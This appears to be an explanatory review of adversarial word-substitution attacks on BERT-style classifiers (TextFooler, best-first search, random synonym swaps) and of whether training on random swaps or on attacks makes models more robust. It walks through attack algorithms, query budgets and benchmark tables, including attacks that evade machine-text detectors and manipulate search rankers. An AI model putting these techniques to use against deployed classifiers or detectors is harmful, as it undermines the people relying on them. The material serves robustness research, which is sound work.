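# Simple word swaps versus adversarial attacks as training data for robust language models

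## What is a nearest-neighbour word swap, and what does an attack add to it?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a passage, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its correct label, and that the model now gets wrong. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

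A common way to make a language model more robust is to add altered sentences to its training data, each with the label of its original. The simpler method needs only a list of near-synonyms. It swaps a word for one of its neighbours on the list and keeps whatever results. An adversarial attack takes more computation. It is a program that runs the target model (the model under attack, or the one that the trainer wants to protect) on many candidate sentences and keeps the one that does the most damage. Each run is called a query, and the computation an attack needs is usually measured in queries. Some experiments have found that random swaps train a model about as well as attacks do, so it is important to establish what the queries add.

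### Why text is different from images

Most early work on adversarial examples concerned images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small for viewers to notice, and can compute those changes from the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain why this approach doesn't carry over to text. Words are discrete, so there is no small step from "perfect" towards "spotless", and readers can see every change. An attacker could move each word to a nearby word in some numerical space, but doing that across a whole sentence without regard for syntax produces text that looks odd to any reader.

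An attacker on text has to preserve meaning, whereas an attacker on images only has to keep the change small. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, formalise this by defining an attack space S(x) for each input x, the set of sentences reachable from x by replacements that should keep the label. A model is robust at x if it labels x correctly and gives the same label to every sentence in S(x), so whether it counts as robust depends on which replacements the researcher allows.

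### Neighbour sets

A word's neighbour set is the set of words that may replace it. Most neighbour sets in this literature come from a word embedding, a table that gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "east" and "west", can have opposite meanings. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe, a widely used embedding, included "west", "north" and "south", while those of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Swaps like these would damage a film-review dataset, because replacing a word with its opposite can reverse a review's correct label.

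Their repair, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors plus dictionary lists of synonyms and antonyms (31,828 and 12,802 pairs) and moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties. Write d for distance, meaning 1 minus the cosine similarity, and mark the moved vectors with a prime:

- Antonym repel: max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)), summed over all antonym pairs. The penalty vanishes once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
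- Synonym attract: d(u′, w′), summed over all synonym pairs.
- Space preservation: max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j)), summed over every word i and each word j that originally lay within distance 0.2 of it. Old neighbours pay a price for drifting apart, which preserves much of what the original embedding captured about words that the dictionary lists leave out.

The three terms get equal weight, and a run takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". Some neighbours are still not synonyms. The five nearest to "expensive" include "afford", and the five nearest to "British" include "London" and "BBC".

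An embedding ranks the entire vocabulary by closeness, so somebody has to decide where the neighbour set stops. The usual practice combines a maximum number of words with a maximum distance. Alzantot and colleagues took the 8 nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes the same construction with 10. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler, took up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (For the same attack, Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list a threshold of 0.5, so the name alone does not settle the setting.)

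These cut-offs determine how many replacements an attack can choose from. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) counts neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding of 65,713 words. At a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, the average word has 0.72 neighbours, and words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average. The ratio of these averages implies that nearly three words in four have no permitted replacement. A generous cut-off, however, admits poor replacements. Chiang and Lee's list of the 30 nearest neighbours of "team" includes "squad" and "group", but also "appliance" and "chore".

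Another common source of neighbours is WordNet, a hand-made dictionary database that groups words into synonym sets, one for each sense of a word. Attacks that use WordNet generally pool the synonyms for all of a word's senses, including those that don't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee give the example of the review "I highly recommend it", where "commend" fits the intended sense of "recommend", but the pool also includes "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense.

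The other source is a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to guess hidden words. One can hide a word and take the model's top guesses for the gap, or feed in the full sentence and take the top candidates at that position. These guesses suit the context, which embedding neighbours often do not, but they may change the meaning. In "the film was ___", for example, "dull" fits the grammar as well as "great". A masked model also has to run again for each sentence, whereas a word's embedding neighbours are the same wherever it occurs. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, could therefore compute all their neighbour sets once and store them.

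### Swaps that never consult the model

The simplest way to use a neighbour set is to replace a word with its nearest neighbour. This closest swap is deterministic, so a given word always gets the same replacement. A random swap instead picks any member of the neighbour set by chance, so repeating it on the same sentence can give different results.

Neither needs a target model, and software for making training data already includes such swaps. TextAttack, the library that Morris and colleagues built, has a recipe that replaces words with counter-fitted neighbours, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 according to TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes CommandLine Use*. The sample output in TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes API* is of mixed quality. The recipe turns "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I cannot engender, I do not understand", which is stiff but acceptable, and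 also into "What I notable create, I do not understand", which is ungrammatical.

Papers use "random" for procedures that query the model different numbers of times, which affects any comparison of the compute they need. Ivgi and Berant's basic version samples sentences from the attack space without running the model. They also test a version that samples up to 1,000 sentences, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that most lowers its confidence in the correct label. This requires as many queries as a serious attack. Berger and colleagues, who use closest and random swaps as attacks, pick each replacement without consulting the model, then use one query to check whether the label has flipped and whether to keep the swap. From here on, "random swap" means the version with no queries, unless the text says otherwise.

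### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack of this kind into a goal, a transformation (the replacement rule), a set of constraints and a search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, around the same four components because many attacks with different names differ in only one of them. In these terms, a swap and an attack have much in common.

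| | Closest swap | Random swap | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | None | Any wrong label |
| Replacement rule | The nearest neighbour | A random neighbour | Any of up to 50 neighbours |
| Constraints | Whatever filters the user sets | Whatever filters the user sets | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity, no stop words |
| Search | None | None | Greedy, most important words first |
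| Queries to the target model | 0 | 0 | Grows with sentence length and neighbours |

The replacement rule and the constraints define the attack space, and the goal and the search select a sentence from it. A random swap can therefore draw on the same sentences as an attack. The attack adds a preference for sentences on which the target model does badly.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers proposing a new search method also tend to change the attack space. A higher success rate could then come from the better search or from looser constraints, and the reader cannot tell which. Comparisons of training data have the same problem if the random swaps and the attack use different neighbour sets, because the experiment then tests the neighbour set and the search together.

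### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is the most important attack to know for understanding later papers. It works in the black-box setting, where the attacker can submit text and see the model's confidence in each label but can't access the model's internals. Jin and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the original sentence, then on the sentence with each word deleted in turn. A word's importance is the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label when that word is gone. If the deletion alone flips the label, the algorithm adds the rise in confidence in the new label, so such words go up the ranking.
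2. Sort the words by importance and discard stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important remaining word, fetch up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding.
4. Drop every neighbour whose part of speech differs from that of the original word.
5. Put each surviving neighbour into the sentence and compare the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. Drop those that fall below a similarity threshold.
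6. Run the target model on each sentence that is left. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
7. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, provided it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 with the next word. The attack fails if the words run out.

Only steps 1 and 6 query the target model. The sentence encoder in step 5 takes computing time that the query count doesn't include.

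TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a word after choosing its replacement. It can therefore miss a replacement that looks second-best on its own but would work in combination with a later change. Ivgi and Berant designed their attack to address this weakness. It keeps the sentences it passed over in a queue, ordered by the model's confidence in the correct label, and returns to them when the current series of changes stops making progress. Yoo and Qi instead sped up the step that ranks words. Their attack ranks them by the size of the gradient at each word's vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the sentence is.

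### One review sentence, three procedures

Take "Perfect performance by the actor" again, with some hypothetical neighbour sets. Suppose that three of its five words have neighbours that pass every filter, listed here from nearest to farthest:

- perfect: flawless, ideal, spotless
- performance: acting, portrayal, rendition
- actor: performer, player, thespian

Replacing "perfect" with its nearest neighbour gives "Flawless performance by the actor", without querying the classifier. We therefore don't know whether the classifier gets this sentence wrong, but we don't need to know that to add the sentence to the training data with the label "positive".

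A random swap picks one of the three words and replaces it with one of that word's three neighbours. It might produce "Perfect performance by the thespian", again without querying the classifier. It has a 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, chance of producing "Spotless performance by the actor", the sentence that the real classifier misclassified.

TextFooler queries the model once on the original sentence and five times on versions with one word missing, such as "performance by the actor" and "Perfect by the actor". If deleting "perfect" lowers the model's confidence in the original label the most, the attack tries replacing it with "flawless", "ideal" and "spotless", using one query for each. Here "spotless" flips the label, so the attack stops after nine queries. If all three had failed, it would have kept the one that lowered confidence the most and moved on to the next word. The worst case for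 the whole sentence is 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 queries.

How many sentences were there to choose from? If N words have M replacements each, every word has M + 1 options, because it can also stay as it is. Removing the one combination in which nothing changes leaves

(M + 1)^N − 1

altered sentences. Here that is 4³ − 1 = 63, few enough to try them all. With twenty replaceable words and three neighbours each it is about 1.1 trillion, while TextFooler would need at most 1 + 20 + 60 = 81 queries. Real datasets cover both extremes. Ivgi and Berant estimate about 28 sentences in the attack space of an average entry in SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, and 2.27 × 10^64 for IMDB, whose reviews average 242 words.

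Researchers often limit the share of words that may change, typically to 10% or 20%, which greatly reduces the number of possible sentences. With three possible replacements for each of the twenty words, allowing at most two changes leaves 20 × 3 + 190 × 9 = 1,770 sentences. Querying the model on each one is still a lot for a single training example, and search methods differ mainly in how they avoid doing so. Yoo and colleagues calculate that the number of queries in a TextFooler-style search grows in proportion to the number of words times the number of replacements. In a greedy search that reconsiders every position after each change, it grows with the square of the number of words. Beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward at once, multiplies the greedy search's query count by the number of solutions it carries.

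### Training on the altered sentences

Yoo and Qi write the objective of adversarial training as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. With θ for the model's parameters, x for a sentence, y for its label and A for the attack, training looks for the θ that minimises the average over the training data of

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

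The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean sentence. The second is the loss on the altered sentence, still with the label y, weighted by α. Yoo and Qi use α = 1, so both terms count equally. If the alteration has changed the correct label, the second term trains the model on a wrong label, so doubts about whether attacks preserve labels matter for training as well as testing.

The attack A(θ, x, y) takes θ as an input because it uses the model to try to find the member of the attack space on which that model does worst. A random swap would be written R(x), without θ, because it picks an arbitrary member of that space.

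A model changes as it trains, so a sentence chosen to fool an earlier version may not fool the current one. Offline augmentation doesn't account for this. It attacks a trained model once for each training example, adds the results to the data, and trains a new model on the enlarged set. Online augmentation repeats the attack throughout training. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of every training batch consists of fresh attacks on the current model. This multiplies the computation, because the search has to run again each time an example is used.

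As a compromise, Yoo and Qi generate new examples before each full pass over the data, by default for only 20% of the training set. They do this partly because of memory limits: attacks use sentence encoders and other networks that do not fit on the same graphics processor as a model in training. Random swaps made without queries avoid this problem, and they cannot become outdated as the model trains because they are chosen without using the model.

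### Two measures of robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right and still gets right under the test attacks. Jin and colleagues call this "after-attack accuracy". Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. An attempt normally starts from an example that the model got right.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 36 of those 90. The attack success rate is 40% and the robust accuracy is 54%. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, so a model can be better than another on one measure and worse on the other. If a weaker model labels 70 reviews correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 21 of them, the success rate is lower, at 30%, but so is the robust accuracy, at 49%. A paper that reports only success rates can make a defence look good when the defence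 has lowered the model's clean accuracy.

Both measures also depend on the attacks used. A model is robust at x only if no sentence in the attack space changes its answer, and a long review has too many such sentences to check them all. A failed attack shows only that one search, with a limited number of queries, did not find a sentence that changes the answer. The robust accuracy reported in a paper is therefore an upper bound, and a better search can only lower it. A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no sentence in the attack space changes the prediction. Ivgi and Berant note that methods for producing certificates work poorly on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, because the bounds loosen with each layer until they are too loose to be useful in practice.

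## Do simple swaps fool models as often as searched attacks?

Simple swaps fool models less often than searched attacks do, and the size of the gap depends on how many replacements the rules allow. The main evidence is a by-product of work by Berger and colleagues, who adapted to text an attack that estimates an image classifier's gradient from queries. Their version queries the model on a sample of a word's neighbours, estimates which direction in the embedding space raises the model's error, and picks the nearest word in that direction. It barely improved on the search methods already in TextAttack, and some of the crude baselines they tested alongside it also came close to those methods.

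Three of the baselines visit each word in a sentence once, in random order, and replace it with a neighbour. One uses the closest neighbour, one the farthest and one a random neighbour. The case for the farthest is that if every permitted replacement is equally acceptable, the least similar one should do the most damage. A fourth baseline, repeated random sampling, passes over the sentence repeatedly, and may change the same word more than once, until it changes the predicted label or reaches a query limit.

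The attacks targeted BERT classifiers for film reviews and for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The strict setting required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word, the same part of speech, and a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are. A looser setting lowered both thresholds to 0.7. The last setting dropped all constraints and allowed any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours to replace it. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate, the average number of queries and the average share of words changed for film reviews.

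| Method | Strict (0.9) | Looser (0.7) | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1% / 5.4 / 12.2% | 27.0% / 8.8 / 20.1% | 55.5% / 13.1 / 30.0% |
| Random neighbour | 11.5% / 5.4 / 11.9% | 33.6% / 8.5 / 20.4% | 68.3% / 12.2 / 50.6% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% / 5.3 / 11.2% | 36.1% / 8.4 / 20.6% | 78.3% / 10.6 / 27.1% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% / 15.1 / 13.9% | 63.9% / 17.7 / 27.9% | 98.7% / 15.9 / 37.5% |
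| Most damaging neighbour, words in random order | 16.8% / 12.5 / 12.9% | 76.7% / 55.0 / 22.9% | 99.6% / 172.8 / 20.2% |
| Most damaging neighbour, important words first (as in TextFooler) | 17.0% / 30.2 / 11.7% | 78.8% / 67.5 / 20.1% | 99.8% / 147.5 / 16.4% |
| Greedy search over all positions | 20.6% / 35.0 / 9.6% | 84.6% / 208.9 / 14.2% | 100% / 1,111.5 / 9.2% |
| Beam search, 8 solutions | 21.8% / 174.9 / 10.1% | 90.2% / 933.3 / 14.3% | 100% / 2,504.1 / 8.9% |
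| Genetic algorithm | 19.4% / 2,658.6 / 10.6% | – | 99.6% / 2,578.6 / 10.3% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% / 2,456.4 / 11.1% | – | 100% / 4,010.2 / 10.5% |

(The genetic algorithm and particle swarm both keep a population of altered sentences and combine the more damaging ones.)

Under strict constraints, the closest swap succeeds about half as often as greedy search, with less than a sixth of the queries. Repeated random sampling matches the success rate of the TextFooler-style search with half the queries. Without constraints, repeated random sampling comes within 1.3 points of greedy search's success rate with about one-seventieth of the queries. Greedy search's extra queries in that setting mostly reduce the share of words changed, from 37.5% with random sampling to 9.2%.

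Simple swaps do much worse relative to greedy search in the looser setting, a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, which appears only in the paper's appendix. Greedy search succeeds 84.6% of the time there, against 27.0% for the closest swap and 33.6% for a random one. This matters because Jin and colleagues reported the same threshold for TextFooler. On SNLI, the single-pass swaps also fall behind at 0.7 (32.0% for closest and 89.1% for greedy), although repeated random sampling stays within five percentage points of greedy search in all three settings.

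### Why strict constraints hide the value of search

Berger and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to a shortage of neighbours. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours, and the part-of-speech and BERTScore rules reduce that number further. If a word has only one permitted neighbour, the closest, farthest, random and most damaging neighbours are all the same word. A result from their own gradient-estimating attack supports this explanation. The attack samples neighbours at random, yet its success rate on film reviews under strict constraints had a standard deviation of zero over three runs. They suspect it had too few neighbours to sample from.

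They conclude that the benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. Both problems shrink the differences between methods. With strict constraints, no method in the table gets above 22%, and without constraints, every method that tests several candidates per word gets close to 100%. The methods differ more in the looser setting, which lies between these extremes. So the results support the claim that simple heuristics nearly suffice when there is little to search or when the number of changed words doesn't matter. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that simple heuristics suffice.

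In the table, ranking words by importance barely raises the success rate on these short reviews (from 16.8% to 17.0% under strict constraints, and from 76.7% to 78.8% at 0.7), though it saves a few edits. Testing all of a word's neighbours and keeping the most damaging one helps far more, raising success at 0.7 from 33.6% to 76.7% when words are tried in random order.

### The baselines are cheap, but they do consult the model

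The heuristics pick a replacement without querying the target function, but they query it after each swap to decide whether to keep the change. Repeated random sampling is therefore a search, a kind of hill climbing with random proposals. The paper's abstract describes the heuristics as working "without querying the target function", which is true only of how they pick replacements.

The 11.5% success rate for random neighbours probably overstates how often a random swap made for training data would fool a model. The procedure that produced this figure makes several attempts at each review and discards backward steps, while swaps made for training data have no such check.

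### Search methods compared on equal terms

Berger and colleagues built on a benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which keeps the attack space fixed and changes only the search. Yoo and colleagues ran ten search variants against BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word). The replacements came from three sources: the counter-fitted embedding with the strict constraints above, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by their elementary units of meaning.

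For BERT on film reviews, changing the source of replacement words affected the success rate much more than changing the search method. With replacements from the embedding space, all ten search variants succeeded between 17.0% and 21.8% of the time. Greedy search succeeded 20.6% of the time with embeddings, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. The search method mattered more in HowNet's larger space, where success rates ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%.

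The searches that used the most queries gained little from them. Particle swarm used on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with eight solutions, leaving out one extreme case, for a success rate only 1.2% higher. Even beam search gains little over greedy search when the search space is tightly restricted. With a strict embedding space, beam search succeeded on 21.8% of 500 film reviews and greedy search on 20.6%, a difference of six reviews for five times the queries. The choice of search makes more difference on longer texts. On Yelp business reviews, with the same embedding space, success ranged from 29.9% with words in random order (61 queries) to 47.2% with particle swarm (20,279 queries).

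Yoo and colleagues also measured success under caps on the number of queries. On both review datasets, searches that fix a word order in advance did best with small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. A random word order beat ranking by deletion at the smallest budgets, because ranking the words takes queries, but it did worse at all other budgets. Even the random-order search tests every permitted replacement at each position, so this benchmark doesn't measure how well a plain random swap would do.

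### Do newer attacks still beat random choices?

Few attack papers from 2025 and 2026 include a random baseline, and those that do usually randomise only which words to change. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attack a small set of words that keep the model's prediction from changing. When they picked that set at random instead, success against an LSTM with 100 queries fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on film reviews. The drop was much larger in *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which studies detectors of machine-written text. Choosing tokens at random there lowered the attack's success rate by 20.81 points. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) also found that targeting words worked better than choosing them at random in tests on Polish. Guided word choice therefore still helps, but how much varies widely with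 the task and the attack.

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for search engines, using attacks that try to raise a document's ranking by adding or substituting a single word related to the user's query. Against a BERT-based ranker on one set of queries, the attack worked 57% of the time when the word was put at the start of the document and 91% when gradients and test scores were used to choose its position. Against a second ranker, built on the T5 model, the same comparison gave 57% and 65%. The benefit of choosing the position this way can evidently depend on the ranker as much as on the attack.

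Other recent papers compare searches only with other searches. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, narrow down the important words by removing whole sentences first. On long film reviews, this cut the queries needed against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* presents a genetic search that cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while another attack, BAE, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic search changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE, and had no part-of-speech or similarity constraint. The comparison therefore confuses the effect of the search with that of the attack space, a problem Yoo and colleagues had criticised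 six years earlier.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, moved most of the search to a stage before the attack. They attacked reviews containing 200 common words, recorded which swaps flipped labels, and scored those swaps in a dictionary. An attack then tries the highest-scoring swaps first. It succeeded on 99.70% of long film reviews with an average of 27.49 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.01% with an average of 106.73. A dictionary built on a similar model, before any tuning on the target, still reached 97.73%. Some swaps therefore work on many sentences and more than one model, so an attacker can find them once and reuse them. The comparison covered eight attacks but no random swaps, so it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed.

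Random swaps account for most of the successes in hard-label attacks, a recent family in which the attacker sees only the model's chosen label and not its confidence. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, gave five of these attacks the same first step, which swaps random words for random synonyms until the label flips. Only then does each attack search for a sentence closer to the original. All five therefore have the same success rate, 90.66% against BERT on film reviews within 50 queries. TextFooler reached 13.69% with 50 queries, many of which it uses to rank the words, and 73.24% with 150. The comparison somewhat favours the random swaps, since TextFooler must also satisfy a sentence-similarity filter. At 50 queries, an older genetic method changed 31% of the words and the new attack changed 14%. As in the unconstrained experiments of 2021, search mainly made the edits smaller.

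### Fooling a model and training one are different jobs

Attack success measures whether a sentence fools the current model. A training example is useful if the model makes fewer mistakes after learning from it. There are several reasons why a sentence that fools the model may not be useful for training, and vice versa.

A sentence that fails to fool the model still counts in the training loss, and if it lowers the model's confidence, the model can still learn from it. The number of queries also matters, since one particle-swarm attack in the strict setting uses as many as about 450 of Berger and colleagues' random attempts. Yoo and colleagues similarly suggest that a faster search may be better for adversarial training even if it succeeds less often.

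An attack can also have a high success rate while often failing to preserve meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeds more than 99% of the time in several tests. Human raters examined a sample of its output, all from a fact-checking dataset, and judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% had changed meaning and 30% was nonsense. Such sentences count as successful attacks, but many may no longer fit the label they would be given in training.

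None of this shows that random swaps are the better training data. The usual argument for using a search is that a sentence the model gets badly wrong produces a large loss, and so a stronger correction. Neither Berger and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues trained a model on the sentences their methods produced, so we can't determine from their success rates which effect is larger.

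## Does training on random swaps protect a model as well as training on attacks?

Random swaps protect a model about as well as attack examples generated once, before training, and they often take less computation. Attacks that run throughout training protect it better, by up to 18 percentage points of robust accuracy on long texts. Both results come from Ivgi and Berant (2021), who trained models on each kind of data and then attacked them. Their abstract overstates the first result, which holds clearly on only one of their three datasets.

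### How the experiment worked

Two of the datasets are SST-2 (short film reviews) and IMDB (long ones). The third, BoolQ, has 16,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph to answer it from. For the film reviews, Ivgi and Berant started from BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models. For BoolQ, they used RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more accurate successor.

All the word swaps, in training and in testing, came from the same attack space. The neighbour lists are those of *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which follows the cut-offs of Alzantot and colleagues. Ivgi and Berant kept a replacement only if it passed three checks:

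- It had to have the same part of speech as the original word.
- It could not raise the text's perplexity by more than 25%. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2.
- The 15 words around the change had to score at least 0.7 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

Each method could change at most 10% of a text's words, rounded up. In BoolQ, the methods could change only the paragraph, and they couldn't change any content word that also appeared in the question.

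Ivgi and Berant estimate that the average attack space contains 28 sentences for SST-2, 3.64 × 10^25 for BoolQ and roughly 10^64 for IMDB. These figures match the formula (M + 1)^N when the average counts are used, so they seem to leave out the 10% limit. With the limit, an SST-2 entry of average length (8.9 words) allows only one change and has six or seven altered versions, fewer than the estimated 28. The same arithmetic gives about 10^14 versions of the average BoolQ paragraph and 10^37 of the average IMDB review, so the order of the three datasets stays the same.

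The study measured robust accuracy by attacking 872 SST-2 sentences, 1,000 IMDB reviews and 1,000 BoolQ questions with TextFooler and with its own attack, allowing 2,000 queries per attack. An example counted as robust only if both attacks failed on it.

### Best-first search

Their own attack treats the attack space as a graph of sentences in which each step replaces one more word. Like TextFooler, it looks for sentences that lower the model's confidence in the correct label.

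An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 neighbours each, so testing every neighbour at every position would take about 350 queries per step. Best-first search takes about 101, because it ranks the positions by trying one random neighbour at each, then tests all the neighbours at only the most promising position. TextFooler also ranks positions first, but only once, whereas best-first search ranks them again after each change.

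Ivgi and Berant use an example to show why it helps to let the search return to sentences it passed over. The best first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.6, and the second-best lowers it to 0.65. A greedy search commits to the 0.6 sentence and fails, because the two adversarial examples can be reached only from the 0.65 sentence. Best-first search also starts with the 0.6 sentence, but goes back to the 0.65 sentence when further replacements all leave the probability above 0.65.

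### Eleven ways to train

The method that needs the least computation adds 1, 4, 8 or 12 random sentences from the attack space to the data for each training example, without running the model to choose them. The offline attacks add one sentence per training example, and the online attacks produce new sentences throughout training. Both kinds of attack may query the model up to 1,000 times per sentence.

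One online method is the version of random sampling that runs the model on 1,000 sentences and keeps the most damaging one. It has no search procedure, since no draw depends on earlier results. But it uses the model's loss to pick the sentence, so it counts as an attack rather than a random swap.

Ivgi and Berant also included FreeLB, which shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss, so it never produces an altered sentence. The slowdown in the table is training time divided by the baseline's.

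| Training | Robust accuracy: SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Slowdown: SST-2 / IMDB / BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 3.9 |
| 1 random sample | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.9 / 1.5 / 2.1 |
| 4 random samples | 83.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 3.8 / 4.5 / 5.1 |
| 8 random samples | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 5.4 / 8.0 / 9.3 |
| 12 random samples | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 6.3 / 11.5 / 13.2 |
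| Offline TextFooler | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 3.0 / 56.1 / 8.6 |
| Offline best-first search | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 5.4 / 60.0 / 63.2 |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 14.8 / 249.3 / 280.4 |
| Online TextFooler | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 3.9 / 58.0 / 28.1 |
| Online best-first search | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 21.1 / 270.7 / 215.9 |

Clean accuracy never fell more than 0.8 points below the baseline's, so the gains in robustness did not come with many extra mistakes on unaltered text.

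### Random samples against offline attacks

Ivgi and Berant report in their abstract that random sampling outperforms offline attacks and trains about ten times faster. On IMDB, four random samples per review beat both offline attacks in about a twelfth of the time. Eight samples reach 60.9, against 49.0 for TextFooler and 54.3 for best-first search. A single random sample does as well as TextFooler. One likely reason is that TextFooler was a weak attack under these strict filters. It reduced the baseline's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% to 70.2%, while trying 2,000 random sentences reduced it to 73.1%.

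The BoolQ results count against the claim. One random sample per question gives a robust accuracy of 52.2, while TextFooler, which also adds one sentence per question, gives 61.5. Random sampling needs eight samples per question to match TextFooler and twelve to beat it. Training takes slightly longer than with TextFooler at eight samples and about one and a half times as long at twelve. Random sampling is still faster than best-first search, which is about five times slower than twelve random samples for almost the same robust accuracy.

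On SST-2, best-first search scores 84.6 and twelve random samples score 84.2, and best-first search takes less compute. But the 0.4-point difference amounts to only three or four of the 872 sentences. All six offline methods, random or searched, score within 1.3 points of one another on this dataset, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

Some of the other gaps are also uncertain. The main text presents every result as an average of three runs, but the appendix shows only one run for both offline attacks on IMDB, offline TextFooler on BoolQ, and all the online methods on those two datasets. On IMDB, eight random samples beat best-first search by 6.6 points, which is probably a real difference because the standard deviation between runs for the random samples was 2.1 points. The 0.7-point lead of twelve samples on BoolQ may not be real, since best-first search varied by 1.8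 points there.

The comparison also depends on whether it is made per sentence or per hour of computing. A sentence found by best-first search helped more than a random one on all three datasets. On BoolQ, one such sentence raised robust accuracy by 12.3 points, compared with 2.2 for a random one. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) found a similar gap in models that read program code when the number of added examples was held equal. Training on examples from a guided search improved performance on altered code by a median of 21.5%, compared with 3.1% and 4.8% for two simpler ways of altering it. Random swaps compensate by taking so little computing that a trainer can add many of them.

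Adding more sentences also means training for longer. Every method made three passes over its data, so a model with twelve random samples per example trained on thirteen sentences for each original, while a model with an offline attack trained on two. Ivgi and Berant did not test repeating the original sentences for the same number of steps, or adding several attack sentences per original. Some of the benefit of eight or twelve samples could therefore come from the extra training, though clean accuracy barely changed.

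FreeLB suits someone who wants a robust film-review classifier without much extra training time. On IMDB, it did better than any number of random samples, reaching 62.5 in 1.8 times the baseline's training time. It did much worse on BoolQ, where four random samples beat it with slightly more training time.

### Attacks that keep up with the model

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* left out training with an online search because it would have been too slow. Two years later, Ivgi and Berant found that online best-first search made training on IMDB take 271 times as long.

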